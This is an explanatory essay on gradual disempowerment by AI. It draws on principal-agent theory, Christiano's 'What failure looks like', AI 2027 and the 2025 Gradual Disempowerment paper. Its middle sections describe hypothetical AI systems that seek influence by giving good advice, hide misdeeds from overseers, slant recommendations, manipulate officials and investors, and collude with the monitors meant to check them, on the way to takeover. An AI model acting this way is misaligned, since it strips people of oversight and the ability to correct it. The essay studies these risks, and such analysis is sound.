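# Does gradual disempowerment require AI to hold formal authority, or is advice enough?

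## Advising, deciding and being in control

Gradual disempowerment is a possible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states that happens step by step and eventually becomes irreversible. Most writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns something more sudden, such as a system that escapes its developers' control or a person who uses one as a weapon. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any person or machine seizing power. Officials, managers and voters keep their positions, while AI systems do more and more of the work and thinking that those positions used to involve. Would AI need the recognised right to make decisions before people lost control, or would it be enough for the people who hold that right to keep taking its advice?

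Suppose a minister signs every bill that an AI system drafts. The constitution gives her the power to sign, and the AI has no formal authority. She could refuse any bill, but in four years she has refused none, because the drafts are good, there are many of them, and nobody left on her staff could write a better one. A lawyer would say that the minister governs, but a political scientist who wanted to predict next year's laws would study the AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes politicians in much this position, who "ostensibly make the decisions" while they look to AI for advice on what to pass and how to write it.

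*Gradual Disempowerment* argues more broadly that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human labour and judgement, so they have to keep people reasonably well and willing. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes that need. Competition pushes firms and governments to adopt it, including reluctant ones, and people gradually lose the influence they had because they were needed, even if each AI system does what its user asked.

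This kind of displacement could involve AI systems that hold office and issue binding decisions. It could also happen as in the minister's case, where people keep all their formal rights.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". Its examples all involve people. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without examining it enough to be able to reject it.

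In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. At first all the projects look alike to both, and at least one is bad enough that neither would choose without learning more. Each then puts effort into doing so. With probability E, the superior learns what every project would yield; otherwise she learns nothing. The same is true of the subordinate, with probability e. The subordinate makes a proposal, which the superior can always overrule.

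If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever her subordinate proposed. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, provided their interests are close enough that she expects to gain from it. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. So if the superior is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e.

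If a superior keeps every formal right but informs herself about only one decision in five (E = 0.2), and her subordinate nearly always knows the answer (e = 0.95), he decides in 76 cases out of a hundred (0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76). She decides in 20, and in the remaining 4 neither knows the answer and there is no project.

Suppose she now gives him the formal right as well. If E and e stay the same, his share rises from 0.76 to 0.95. The difference, 0.19, is E × e, the probability that both of them are informed. Aghion and Tirole state the general result that who holds authority over a decision matters only when both parties know what they are choosing between. On these numbers, giving the AI the minister's formal authority would change at most 19 decisions in a hundred, while the AI already settles 76 without it.

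How much the superior loses depends on α, the share of her best possible profit, B, that she can expect when the subordinate's favourite project goes ahead. α is greater than 0 and at most 1. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB. With α = 0.9, that comes to 0.884B, and most people would say the office was well run. With α = 0.5, it is only 0.58B, even though real authority is divided in exactly the same way.

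It matters for AI that her formal right becomes worthless in the uninformed cases only because Aghion and Tirole assume that his proposals never leave her worse off than doing nothing. They note that if one of the candidate projects would harm her, she can withhold approval until he shows that he is not proposing that one. Similarly, a minister who cannot judge a bill can still refuse to sign until someone demonstrates that it leaves the pension fund solvent. This works only if she asks for the demonstration and can verify it.

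There is also reason to expect her to check less often as the adviser improves, because being informed herself becomes less valuable. Its value to her is (1 − αe)B. With α = 0.9, that is 0.55B when the adviser knows the answer half the time and 0.145B when the adviser knows it 95% of the time. This holds even if she is diligent and the adviser is honest. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency also reduce checking. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one who must decide quickly investigates cursorily or not at all. An AI that drafts faster than a ministry can read adds to both pressures.

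The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model has interests of his own, such as perks, career prospects and an easier life. The same arithmetic applies to an AI adviser if its recommendations lean away from what the person deciding would choose, even if the AI wants nothing. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives one reason they might. Companies that buy AI for decision support also get the value judgements that the vendor trained into it, and they cannot renegotiate them. Park compared versions of one openly available model before and after such training, and the trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. Park explicitly connects this to Aghion and Tirole, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real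 authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

Formal authority still matters. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a principal who can give a decision either to a human agent or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, but the human puts effort into learning about the options only when sufficiently motivated. When the principal needs that effort, she becomes more likely to leave the decision with the human. The formal right to decide then has some value even where machines give better answers, because it motivates a person to study the question.

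### From informing to deciding

The table lists five levels of AI involvement in a decision and, for each, what the minister would have to do to get an outcome other than the one the AI favours.

| Position of the AI | What it does | What the minister must do to get a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Supplies facts, forecasts or summaries | Draw her own conclusion from them |
| Recommends | Names the course it rates best | Reject it and choose another |
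| Drafts the options | Produces the list from which she picks | Notice that something is missing and ask for it |
| Decides unless overruled | Makes a choice that takes effect if she does nothing | Find out in time and step in |
| Decides finally | Makes a choice that she has no right to reverse | Change the rules that give it this power |

In the top three rows the AI is an adviser and the minister has all the formal authority. The AI holds formal authority outright only in the last row. Its real authority need not increase in the same order. An AI adviser can in effect set a budget if nobody in the cabinet would dare to contradict its forecast. An AI that decides by default may have rather little influence if its supervisor is alert and well staffed.

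The influence of drafting the options is easy to underrate because a person still visibly makes the choice. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, a framework for research teams that mix people and AI, observe that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives appear can shape a decision without having final approval. They consider human approval substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming a formality, and the person may take the blame for outcomes they could not control.

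When the AI decides unless overruled, silence counts as consent. Aghion and Tirole have a version of this arrangement, which they call contingent delegation: the subordinate may start a project without prior approval, and the superior can stop it afterwards at some loss to herself. She steps in only when she would lose more by leaving the project alone than by stopping it. This is sensible in each case, but the losses can add up. If she would lose 10 by stopping a project and loses 9 by leaving it alone, she lets it continue, and after a thousand such projects she has lost 9,000.

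Designers of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, have drawn up similar scales based on the user's role. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user moves from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as the agent's autonomy increases. The paper lists how to prevent disengagement and "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved design question for the approver level. The observer can read activity logs but can intervene only with an emergency off switch. Users can come to depend on AI well before either stage. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, records over-reliance as a risk at Level 1 of one scale, one level below the point at which AI takes on a substantive role.

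Execution, meaning carrying a decision out, is a separate power from those on this scale, and an AI at any position may have it or lack it. For example, a system that pays out benefits under rules that officials wrote and approved executes but decides nothing. Another system may make the final decision on which applications succeed while human clerks send the letters. Zheng and colleagues describe a research system, AutoResearchClaw, in which AI agents run the whole pipeline and a human researcher controls, at set checkpoints, whether the work proceeds.

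Separating decisions from their execution matters because the people who carry out a decision can refuse, stall or question it. A minister with a bad bill still needs civil servants to administer it. If the AI that drafted the bill also administers it, that check disappears, even though nobody gave the AI the right to decide. But an adviser that can't carry out decisions needs a person's cooperation every time.

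### Anchoring and the weight of advice

Everything so far treats acceptance as a yes or a no. People often move part of the way towards advice, and psychologists measure how far. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, defines the weight of advice as the distance a person moves from a first estimate, divided by the distance from that estimate to the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

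Suppose an official estimates that a programme will cost 100 million, an adviser says 160 million, and the official settles on 130 million. The official closed 30 million of the 60 million gap, so the weight of the advice is 30/60 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the official adopted it completely.

Yaniv asked thirty students to date fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own estimate beside another student's, and gave a final answer, with a small bonus for accuracy. The mean weight they put on the advice was 0.27, and 28 of the thirty averaged below 0.5, so most stayed close to their first estimates. This figure should not be applied to AI, because an adviser with a long record of being right differs from a fellow student picked at random. The more knowledgeable students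 also discounted advice more, so a low weight partly reflects prior knowledge.

The average weight people give to advice can also hide differences that matter greatly for the question of who governs. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice taking as a process in which people may ignore the advice, adopt it whole, or settle somewhere between. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from a minister who compromises halfway on every draft, or from one who signs half of them unchanged and rejects the rest.

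Anchoring is a related effect in which a figure or answer that a person has already seen pulls their later judgement towards it. This can happen even if the person doesn't regard the figure as informative. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler gave people the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. Over four experiments, people gave the arbitrary anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still systematically shifted their final judgements. A minister who reads a draft, dislikes it and decides to start again may therefore end up closer to it than if she had never read it.

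This weight is hard to measure in an office because the formula needs the official's first estimate, and the adviser's draft usually arrives before the official has made one. Suppose the official sees the adviser's 160 before forming any view, and answers 150. If the official would have said 100 without the advice, the weight is 50/60, or about 0.83. If the official would have said 140, it is 0.5, and if 150, it is 0. The final answer is the same in all three cases, so it can't show which weight is right. Asking the official afterwards does not help much, because by then the adviser's figure may also have influenced what the official recalls.

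Asking everyone for a first estimate would show how much weight each person gives the advice, but it changes the situation. Yaniv (2012) suggests that people who already hold an opinion process others' opinions differently from people who do not. Researchers can instead assign people at random to see the advice or not, and compare the answers. This gives the average effect for the group but not the weight for any one person, and it needs a control group, which a ministry does not have.

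### When advice would be enough

Advice alone can disempower people only if they routinely follow it, it leads to outcomes they would not have brought about themselves, and they have lost the ability to override it or fail to do so when it matters.

Uptake, the share of advice that the decision-maker adopts, is the easiest of these measures to count and the easiest to misread. The superior discussed earlier is informed with probability E = 0.2. In the simple case of Aghion and Tirole's model, α is the probability that both parties prefer the same project. If α = 0.9, she rejects a proposal only when she is informed and disagrees, which happens 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time, so uptake is 98%. Uptake is also 98% for a superior who studies every proposal and happens to agree with 98% of them, but she is in full control. Aghion and Tirole caution that counts of overrulings can mislead because subordinates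 don't propose what they know will be rejected. An AI adviser trained on past approvals could produce the same pattern.

Routinely accepting advice does no harm by itself if the advice matches what people would have chosen had they understood the matter as well as the adviser. Without that condition, any adviser who changed people's minds by informing them would count as taking control. In the 98% example, the uninformed superior gets a project she would have rejected in 7.6% of all decisions (0.76 × 0.1). These cases are ordinary error if they scatter in all directions, but if they lean the same way across many ministries, they add up to a direction that nobody chose. Detecting that lean requires some record of what people would have done unaided, which disappears when they start from the AI's draft.

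The ability to override an AI, by rejecting or reversing what it recommended or did, separates a bad period from a permanent loss. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) hold that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Formal authority could persist without effective influence only if people had also lost realistic means of restoring that influence. Those means include more than vetoing single decisions. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) separates the question of who decides from that of who may change the decider. A minister who has never rejected an AI's draft bill is still in charge if she can replace the system that writes the drafts and would do so when it served her badly. For that, she needs another way to get bills written and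 someone who can tell her when to switch. Four years without a refusal do not show that she has lost either, but a bill that she had strong reason to stop, and could not stop or did not recognise, would.

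## Paul Christiano's 2019 account of failing proxies

The minister in the previous section would lose control if she could no longer recognise a bill that she had strong reason to stop. In his 2019 post *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent a training method behind modern chatbots, described how a whole society could end up in that position. The post presents two scenarios, both different from the familiar picture of a malicious system that takes its makers by surprise. Part I, on which *Gradual Disempowerment* later drew, is a slow loss of control as institutions pursue whatever they can measure. Part II is a sudden collapse after AI systems that seek influence have spread through the economy and the state.

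Both describe what Christiano thought would happen if people failed at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what they want. In the comments under his post, he wrote that his median expectation was for people to do this well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Getting what people can measure

Christiano begins Part I with the limits of trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, because the results come in quickly. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. The helper has to understand the question. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their control over resources.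 Reported crime and paper wealth are proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for a goal. Proxy failure is the harm that comes from optimising a proxy that no longer tracks its goal.

Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to make this worse because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Suppose a police force judges new procedures by how far reported crime falls. Useful changes, such as better street lighting, cut reports by at most 5%. One possible change in a thousand, such as a complaint form so long that people give up on it, cuts reports by 30% without preventing any crime. If the force tries 20 changes at random, the chance of finding at least one such trick is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. If software tries 5,000 in simulation, the chance is 1 − 0.999^5000, or over 99%, and the force adopts the trick because it scores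 better than the changes that would reduce crime.

The example of the long form comes from the comments, where Donald Hobson used it to argue that the danger is limited. People would quickly see the problem and correct it, and after many corrections he expected such AI to be about as well aligned as modern capitalism. Christiano accepts that corrections would work for a while. But each correction removes only the tricks that somebody noticed, so the remaining tricks are increasingly ones that people cannot see. Eventually, he argues, making corrections becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand that job to trial and error as well. The process that is supposed to fix the proxies then pursues an easily measured goal of its own.

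One of his examples is legislation, which closely matches the minister's case. An AI that drafts bills to win approval can win it by solving problems or by changing what voters and ministers perceive. Christiano expects that changing perceptions would eventually become the main route, through increasingly convincing accounts of where the world is going and what matters. He also doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and critics would struggle to show that the AI's implicit aims were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that tried to slow this down would fall behind economically and militarily.

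In the comments, Tobias Baumann asked why AI would make this problem worse. Human organisations also pursue what is easy to measure, he argued, and a generally intelligent system could pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that he was describing the most likely failure of methods that try many things and do more of what works, and agreed that AI in general doesn't necessarily have this weakness. Rohin Shah expected people to use capable AI to improve their own reasoning, which assumes that the AI advises them honestly.

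Carl Shulman's doubt matters more for treating Part I as a complete route to disempowerment. He thought the halfway state was unstable, because people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to build better aligned AI and undo much of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano has since taken a similar view, that the measurement problem would be locked in mainly by AI systems seeking power. He also conceded to Shulman that the slow part might look rather brief to an onlooker, because AI would speed up everything else. So AI advisers that serve a bad measure could badly mislead people, but lasting disempowerment would also require something that stopped people from ever correcting the problem.

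### Systems that seek influence

Part II adds that element. Training an AI system amounts to searching through a huge number of policies, or ways of responding to situations, and keeping those that score well. Some of these policies might aim to gain influence. Scoring well on almost any task would serve that aim, because developers give more responsibility to systems that perform well and change or discard the rest.

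One reader found this circular, since training rewards a policy for its score and never for the influence the score brings. Christiano answered with the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It would work out that it needs a good score now to get paperclips later, so it would earn the same score as a policy that simply did the job, and survive training.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce such policies. They might be common because many goals would give a system reason to seek influence, while few match what its developers intended. But training changes a system in small steps, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any version is sophisticated enough to scheme.

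Influence-seekers are difficult to select against once they exist, because if developers give more influence to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to get influence. Christiano discusses a related problem in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. Suppose a system disables a server, and a human finds out and gives it a low score. The system might learn to leave servers alone or to keep humans from finding out. Both would avoid the low score, and Christiano considers it unclear which one training would teach. He also expects AI to do most of the monitoring of other AI, since few people would understand what the systems were doing. The monitors could then have the same fault as the systems they watch.

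The ending is sudden because the incentives change for many systems at about the same time. While people could still recover from a widespread failure, a system that misbehaved would risk losing its position. After that, it would have little more to gain from cooperating with human institutions. Christiano thinks this point would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, their failures would deepen the crisis, and others would follow. People might get little warning, because promptly fixing small failures can prevent the medium-sized one that would have alarmed them.

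Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. He added that the world may already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make such coups likely. Wei Dai answered that such failures don't need close coordination, and gave the example of the many Chinese military commanders who became warlords in the same period. Ngo later lowered his confidence in the scenario because he found it too vague. In particular, he asked whether a failure would be irreversible only if AI controlled armed forces, or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough.

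### Investors, policymakers and generals

Ngo's question bears directly on authority. Christiano's account doesn't require governments or shareholders to give AI the formal right to decide. Three short passages describe quite different ways people could keep that right and still lose real authority.

In Part I, investors still own shares in increasingly profitable companies and sometimes try to use the profits to affect the world. Eventually their advisers "manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact". Suppose an investor wants to bring clean water to ten towns, and her advisers steer her towards a foundation that publishes excellent reports but digs no wells. Her advisers only need to control what she believes, because she makes the decision and sends the money herself, and every report she reads describes the project as a success.

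The investor is worse off than the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. That superior knows she is uninformed and can withhold approval until her subordinate proves his case. The investor sees no reason to ask for proof, and if she did ask, the same advisers would supply it.

In a 2021 interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano gave a similar example with an important difference. He imagined somebody who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever really happens. This person can tell something is wrong but never finds out whom to hold accountable. Better information would help only up to a point, because the subordinates still would not carry out the instructions.

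In Part II, Christiano describes influence-seeking systems that initially make "apparently-reasonable policy recommendations in order to be more widely consulted for advice". These recommendations may be excellent. A finance ministry could follow fifty of them, benefit every time, and sensibly conclude that the government should also consult the system about defence. An audit would find nothing wrong with the recommendations, because the system gave good advice to gain a better position for later. At this stage, people routinely follow the advice, but they can still override it, and it has not led to outcomes they would have rejected. But they have more and more to lose by doing without it.

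Near the end of the post, Christiano describes a world in which AI runs much of the police, the bureaucracy and the armed forces, and leaders discover that they have only "nominal authority". Military leaders might give an order that has no effect, and their attempts to restore control could fail in the same way. This can happen without anyone deceiving them, and they may understand their situation perfectly. They still have the right to command, but they can't use it to regain control over how their orders are carried out.

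The investor's advisers and the ministry's adviser only need to be able to communicate, but the ignored order requires machines that act, or at least people who obey machines. Much of Part II depends on this requirement, which readers can easily miss. Shulman complained in the comments that the post led people to imagine a catastrophe without robot armies, and that one news article had taken "influence" to mean influence over people. Christiano agreed that the word probably gave the wrong idea, since he had meant it to include control of the military as a central example.

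### A sudden ending with advice alone

Christiano's cascade consists of automated systems failing one after another, so it could not happen if AI could only give advice. People would drive the trucks, run the power stations, move the money and carry the weapons, even if nearly all of them consulted AI about how to do it.

Something similar might happen if many institutions relied on the same few AI advisers and the advice turned bad everywhere in the same crisis. Banks would get harmful advice about which loans to call in, and hospitals about which patients to move. But people would have to carry out each recommendation, so the damage could spread only as fast as they acted, and some would hesitate or check with a colleague first. Afterwards people would still control the equipment, and no machine could force them to keep following the advice.

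Just after describing the ignored order, Christiano adds that similar "bloodless revolutions" are possible if influence-seekers operate legally, or by manipulation and deception. He gives no details, but in a legal version, AI advisers might persuade a legislature over several years to let AI collect taxes, then manage the courts' paperwork, and then direct the police. Each step would be lawful and look sensible at the time. By the end, AI would be executing decisions and may hold formal authority too. It would have used advice to obtain the powers that made the loss of human control final.

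In principle, an AI could use manipulation to have humans take all the action. An order to soldiers fails just as surely if advisers they trust have convinced them that it is unlawful. Vanessa Kosoy argued in the comments that a takeover could work mostly through persuasion, and that most of any violence might be between people. Another post, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, cites powerful historical figures and suggests that an AI could choose people to act for it and help them take over a country, although its author expects that there are much quicker paths. The author also reports a friend's objection that society notices new tactics and pushes back. That objection is especially strong if AI can only talk, because it would have to persuade many people who have conflicting interests and talk to one another, and keep them persuaded for as long as they could change their minds.

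Christiano told Filan that delegation to AI would be hard to undo for two reasons: people may have no alternative that works nearly as well, and the AI systems may be able to stop them from switching. The first reason applies fully to an AI that only advises. A ministry whose last competent drafter retired ten years ago would face years of worse laws if it dismissed the AI. The second reason applies only if the AI can act, or can get others to act for it. In a November 2026 lecture, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano said that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

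Advice alone could therefore create a dependence that is very hard to end. The abrupt and unrecoverable loss in Part II seems to also require either machines that carry out decisions or a great many people whom AI has persuaded to act for it.

### Advice and action in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also moves from gradual change to a sudden ending, with dates for the steps. An invented American company, OpenBrain, is racing a Chinese rival. In one of the two endings, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, a model that the company's safety researchers suspect of working against them. The table separates what the AI systems do as advisers on this path from what they have the power to do themselves.

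| Date in the scenario | Advice | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Agent-3 suggests how OpenBrain should allocate resources and handle the government | 250,000 copies write, test and release code on their own |
| September 2027 | Staff can barely follow the research that Agent-4 reports to them | Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily business and its cybersecurity |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 makes sure that the oversight committee sees evidence in favour of trusting it | OpenBrain gives it more autonomy in areas that include lobbying and military research |
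| December 2027 | Agent-5 is becoming a trusted adviser to most senior officials | It wins more autonomy as it proves useful |
| 2028 | Authorities almost always accept its recommendations | It controls OpenBrain's computing power, manages factory construction and enters the armed forces |
| 2030 | Its successor easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live | The successor directs a vast robot economy and takes over |

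Advice helps AI gain most of its later powers. In June 2027, staff become less wary of deferring to Agent-3 because it has a good record on short-term decisions. Agent-3 also tends to tell people what they want to hear, which makes it less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate. Part I of Christiano's account is based on the same divide between what people can and cannot measure.

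By December, Agent-5 is slanting its advice, trading favours between politicians and playing down arguments for steps against its interests. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and commanders put aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. According to the scenario, none of this requires extraordinary persuasion, and the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

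In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future. The mass deployment in the armed forces has not happened yet, and the robot factories do not exist. People could probably still shut the AI down if they tried, which is why Agent-5 prefers to work through the existing political establishment. They lose that chance while their formal powers are intact and the officials who could use those powers know Agent-5 mainly as an adviser.

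But Agent-5 already does much more than advise. It designed a large part of the system that monitors it, and Agent-4, one of its monitors, is colluding with it. Without those advantages it might have failed to keep damaging evidence from the oversight committee, and we can't tell from the scenario how far it would have got through conversation alone. The writers also acknowledge that they are guessing at the strategies of systems more capable than people. *AI 2027* makes the path from trusted advice to armed force easier to imagine, but it is weak evidence about how likely that path is.

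In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI Futures Project later explored the possibility that Agent-4 would put up a fight, which it considers plausible. A system that could only give advice might well convince the people in charge not to shut it down, but if it failed, it would have no way to stop them.

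## The 2025 gradual disempowerment paper

Christiano's second scenario and *AI 2027* both depend on AI systems that secretly seek influence. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors released in January 2025, describes a loss of human influence that could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The paper examines the economy, culture and the state in turn, and AI has a different role in each.

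### Six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them serving people, as described earlier: people's deliberate choices and the systems' need for human labour and thinking.
3. If that need shrinks, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
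4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several go wrong together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

None of the six requires AI to hold formal authority. The argument depends most on the third, and it isn't obvious why a vote should count for less when a factory no longer needs workers. The reasoning is that votes count partly because of what voters could withhold if ignored. A government that ignores an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd.

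In *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, one of the co-authors has since revised an example for the fifth claim. He used to illustrate the link between economic and political power with AI systems that lobby governments. He now thinks the truth is more mundane, since the investment firm a16z and OpenAI are putting 100 million dollars into lobbying themselves. He expects disempowerment generally to start with people acting for their own local reasons. The early steps would then need neither AI authority nor AI advice.

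### What AI has to do in each system

Disempowerment in the economy requires AI to do far more than advise. Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better. They also let it decide what to buy, whom to hire and where to invest, because waiting for a person to approve each decision would put them behind competitors that don't wait. The directors may keep their legal powers, but AI does the work and makes most of the choices. Workers displaced by earlier machines found other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI differs because it could compete for nearly all of the other jobs too.

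"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be well off, even much richer than now, but they command a shrinking share of an economy that mostly serves other ends. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably get what they need. For example, households might spend 70 of an economy's yearly output of 100. If output grows to 1,000 and household spending to 140, people can buy twice as much, but their share falls from 70% to 14%. Firms that once followed household demand now sell mainly to other firms and their machines. The loss becomes absolute if those buyers bid up land and energy until 140 buys less food and heating than 70 used to. Sienicki and Sienicki also allow for the relative case, in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over civilisation's direction.

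Formal authority matters little in culture, since nobody has a recognised right to decide which songs, jokes or moral views catch on. Until recently, ideas needed people to think of them and pass them on, which put some limit on ideas that harmed the people who held them. AI can now write the songs, choose what listeners hear next and keep them company. The *Roundup* describes a small and strange example in which chatbot personas spread by getting users to post text on Reddit, where later models may learn from it. AI can have this kind of effect just by communicating, so culture comes closest to a case of influence through advice alone.

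Culture also makes the loss harder to recognise. The test in the minister's case was whether advice led to outcomes that people would not have brought about themselves. If a chatbot has shaped what someone wants over ten years, her choices may match her wants, so the test would not detect a problem.

Within the state, AI could both do people's work and advise them. States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and AI can replace them in these roles only by doing the work. But "Gradual Disempowerment" also describes politicians who ask AI what the law is, what to pass and how to draft it. In that passage people "nominally maintain sovereignty" while the AI recommends and drafts. Relative disempowerment might leave citizens living comfortably under a government they can't steer, while absolute disempowerment would leave them unable to protect their property or safety from that government.

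Kulveit and his co-authors presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 under a blunter title, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The abstract keeps the same three systems and two sources of human influence, with light rewording. The conference's lay summary lists "decision making" among the functions in which machines will outcompete people, along with labour, art and companionship. It does not distinguish between an AI that decides and one whose recommendations people adopt. Neither the abstract nor the summary makes formal AI authority a condition for the loss of human influence.

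### Being needed and making the decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* usually mentions human labour and human thinking together, which obscures the difference between two ways of losing influence. In the first, institutions stop needing people, so wages, taxes and the possibility of refusing an order no longer give anyone leverage. In the second, institutions may need people as much as ever, but AI in effect makes the decisions.

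Suppose again that AI can only give advice, and that ministers, generals and company directors in one country all follow it. People there still do the physical work, so they earn wages and pay tax on them, and soldiers can still refuse orders. AI advice could determine nearly every policy while the government still depended on its population almost as much as before.

AI that only gives advice would somewhat reduce institutions' dependence on people, because giving advice is itself a job. If a quarter of a country's wages went to lawyers, analysts and others who sell advice, and AI replaced all of them, up to a quarter of the wage bill would disappear. AI guidance might also let a novice do an experienced electrician's work, which would lower the electrician's pay and bargaining power, though a person would still have to do the wiring. So advice alone can make particular people dispensable,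 including some who are powerful now, but it can't make institutions independent of people in general.

People can also lose influence while still making their own decisions. Citizens might study every bill and vote carefully, but if their state is funded by the profits of automated firms and relies on machines for its defence, they have very little leverage to get what they want. *Position* makes the same point about money, arguing that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

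Oil wealth offers a partial test of how strong that incentive is. The *Roundup* discusses Norway, where oil pays for about a quarter of government spending. People often cite Norway as a mature democracy that has coped well with sudden wealth, but a bestselling Norwegian book argues that the money has harmed the country, on evidence that includes high rates of sick leave and school dropout and slow productivity growth. The *Roundup* finds it hard to draw a firm lesson from this. Even if the book is right, those harms are not a loss of representation, and Norway still depends on Norwegians for most of its revenue and all of its police. A fairer test would be a state that did not need its people at all, but no such state has ever existed.

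Armed forces are the clearest example of where advice stops being enough to disempower people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument of Kulveit and colleagues to them. Declining a superior AI system may look irresponsible to a defence ministry, and as AI takes over more of the fighting, operations become too complex and opaque for people to oversee. The paper also raises the question of whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. When an AI only advises a general, every soldier under him can still refuse orders, but a drone that picks its own targets leaves no room for refusal unless someone designs it in.

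Advice can lead to replacement, as in the lawful version of Christiano's "bloodless revolutions", but people lose their leverage only when machines take over the work.

### A parliament that passes AI-drafted bills

Lawmakers already use AI to write legislation. In 2023 the American congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT, which he called the first of its kind in Congress, according to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reported that a group of House Republicans proposed 1.6 trillion dollars in spending and tax cuts with the help of a tool that generates provisions to fit a Senate budget rule.

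Suppose AI drafts every bill for a parliament of 200 members, and the members adopt nearly all of them. The AI has no vote and can't carry anything out. The members and the public still have at least four ways to resist: they can vote a bill down, consult a rival adviser, replace the members at an election, or count on officials to refuse.

To vote down bad bills, members of a parliament need to know which bills are bad. Suppose AI makes drafting so easy that the parliament considers 1,000 bills a year, each 80 pages long. At 20 pages an hour, reading them all would take one member 4,000 hours, or roughly two working years, but 200 members sharing the work would need only 20 hours each. The parliament could therefore read every bill it passes, provided members trust the colleagues who read the rest. The power to vote bills down would fail as a check only if the volume grew far beyond that,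 or if the members doing the reading started relying on AI summaries of AI-written bills.

The British government's handling of public consultations shows how little of the source material people may read when AI sorts it for them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes an in-house tool that sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry into themes in around two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have checked each one. They may not have needed to, if they took a good sample. But if the tool had left out a theme altogether, they would have had trouble noticing unless they went back to the responses themselves.

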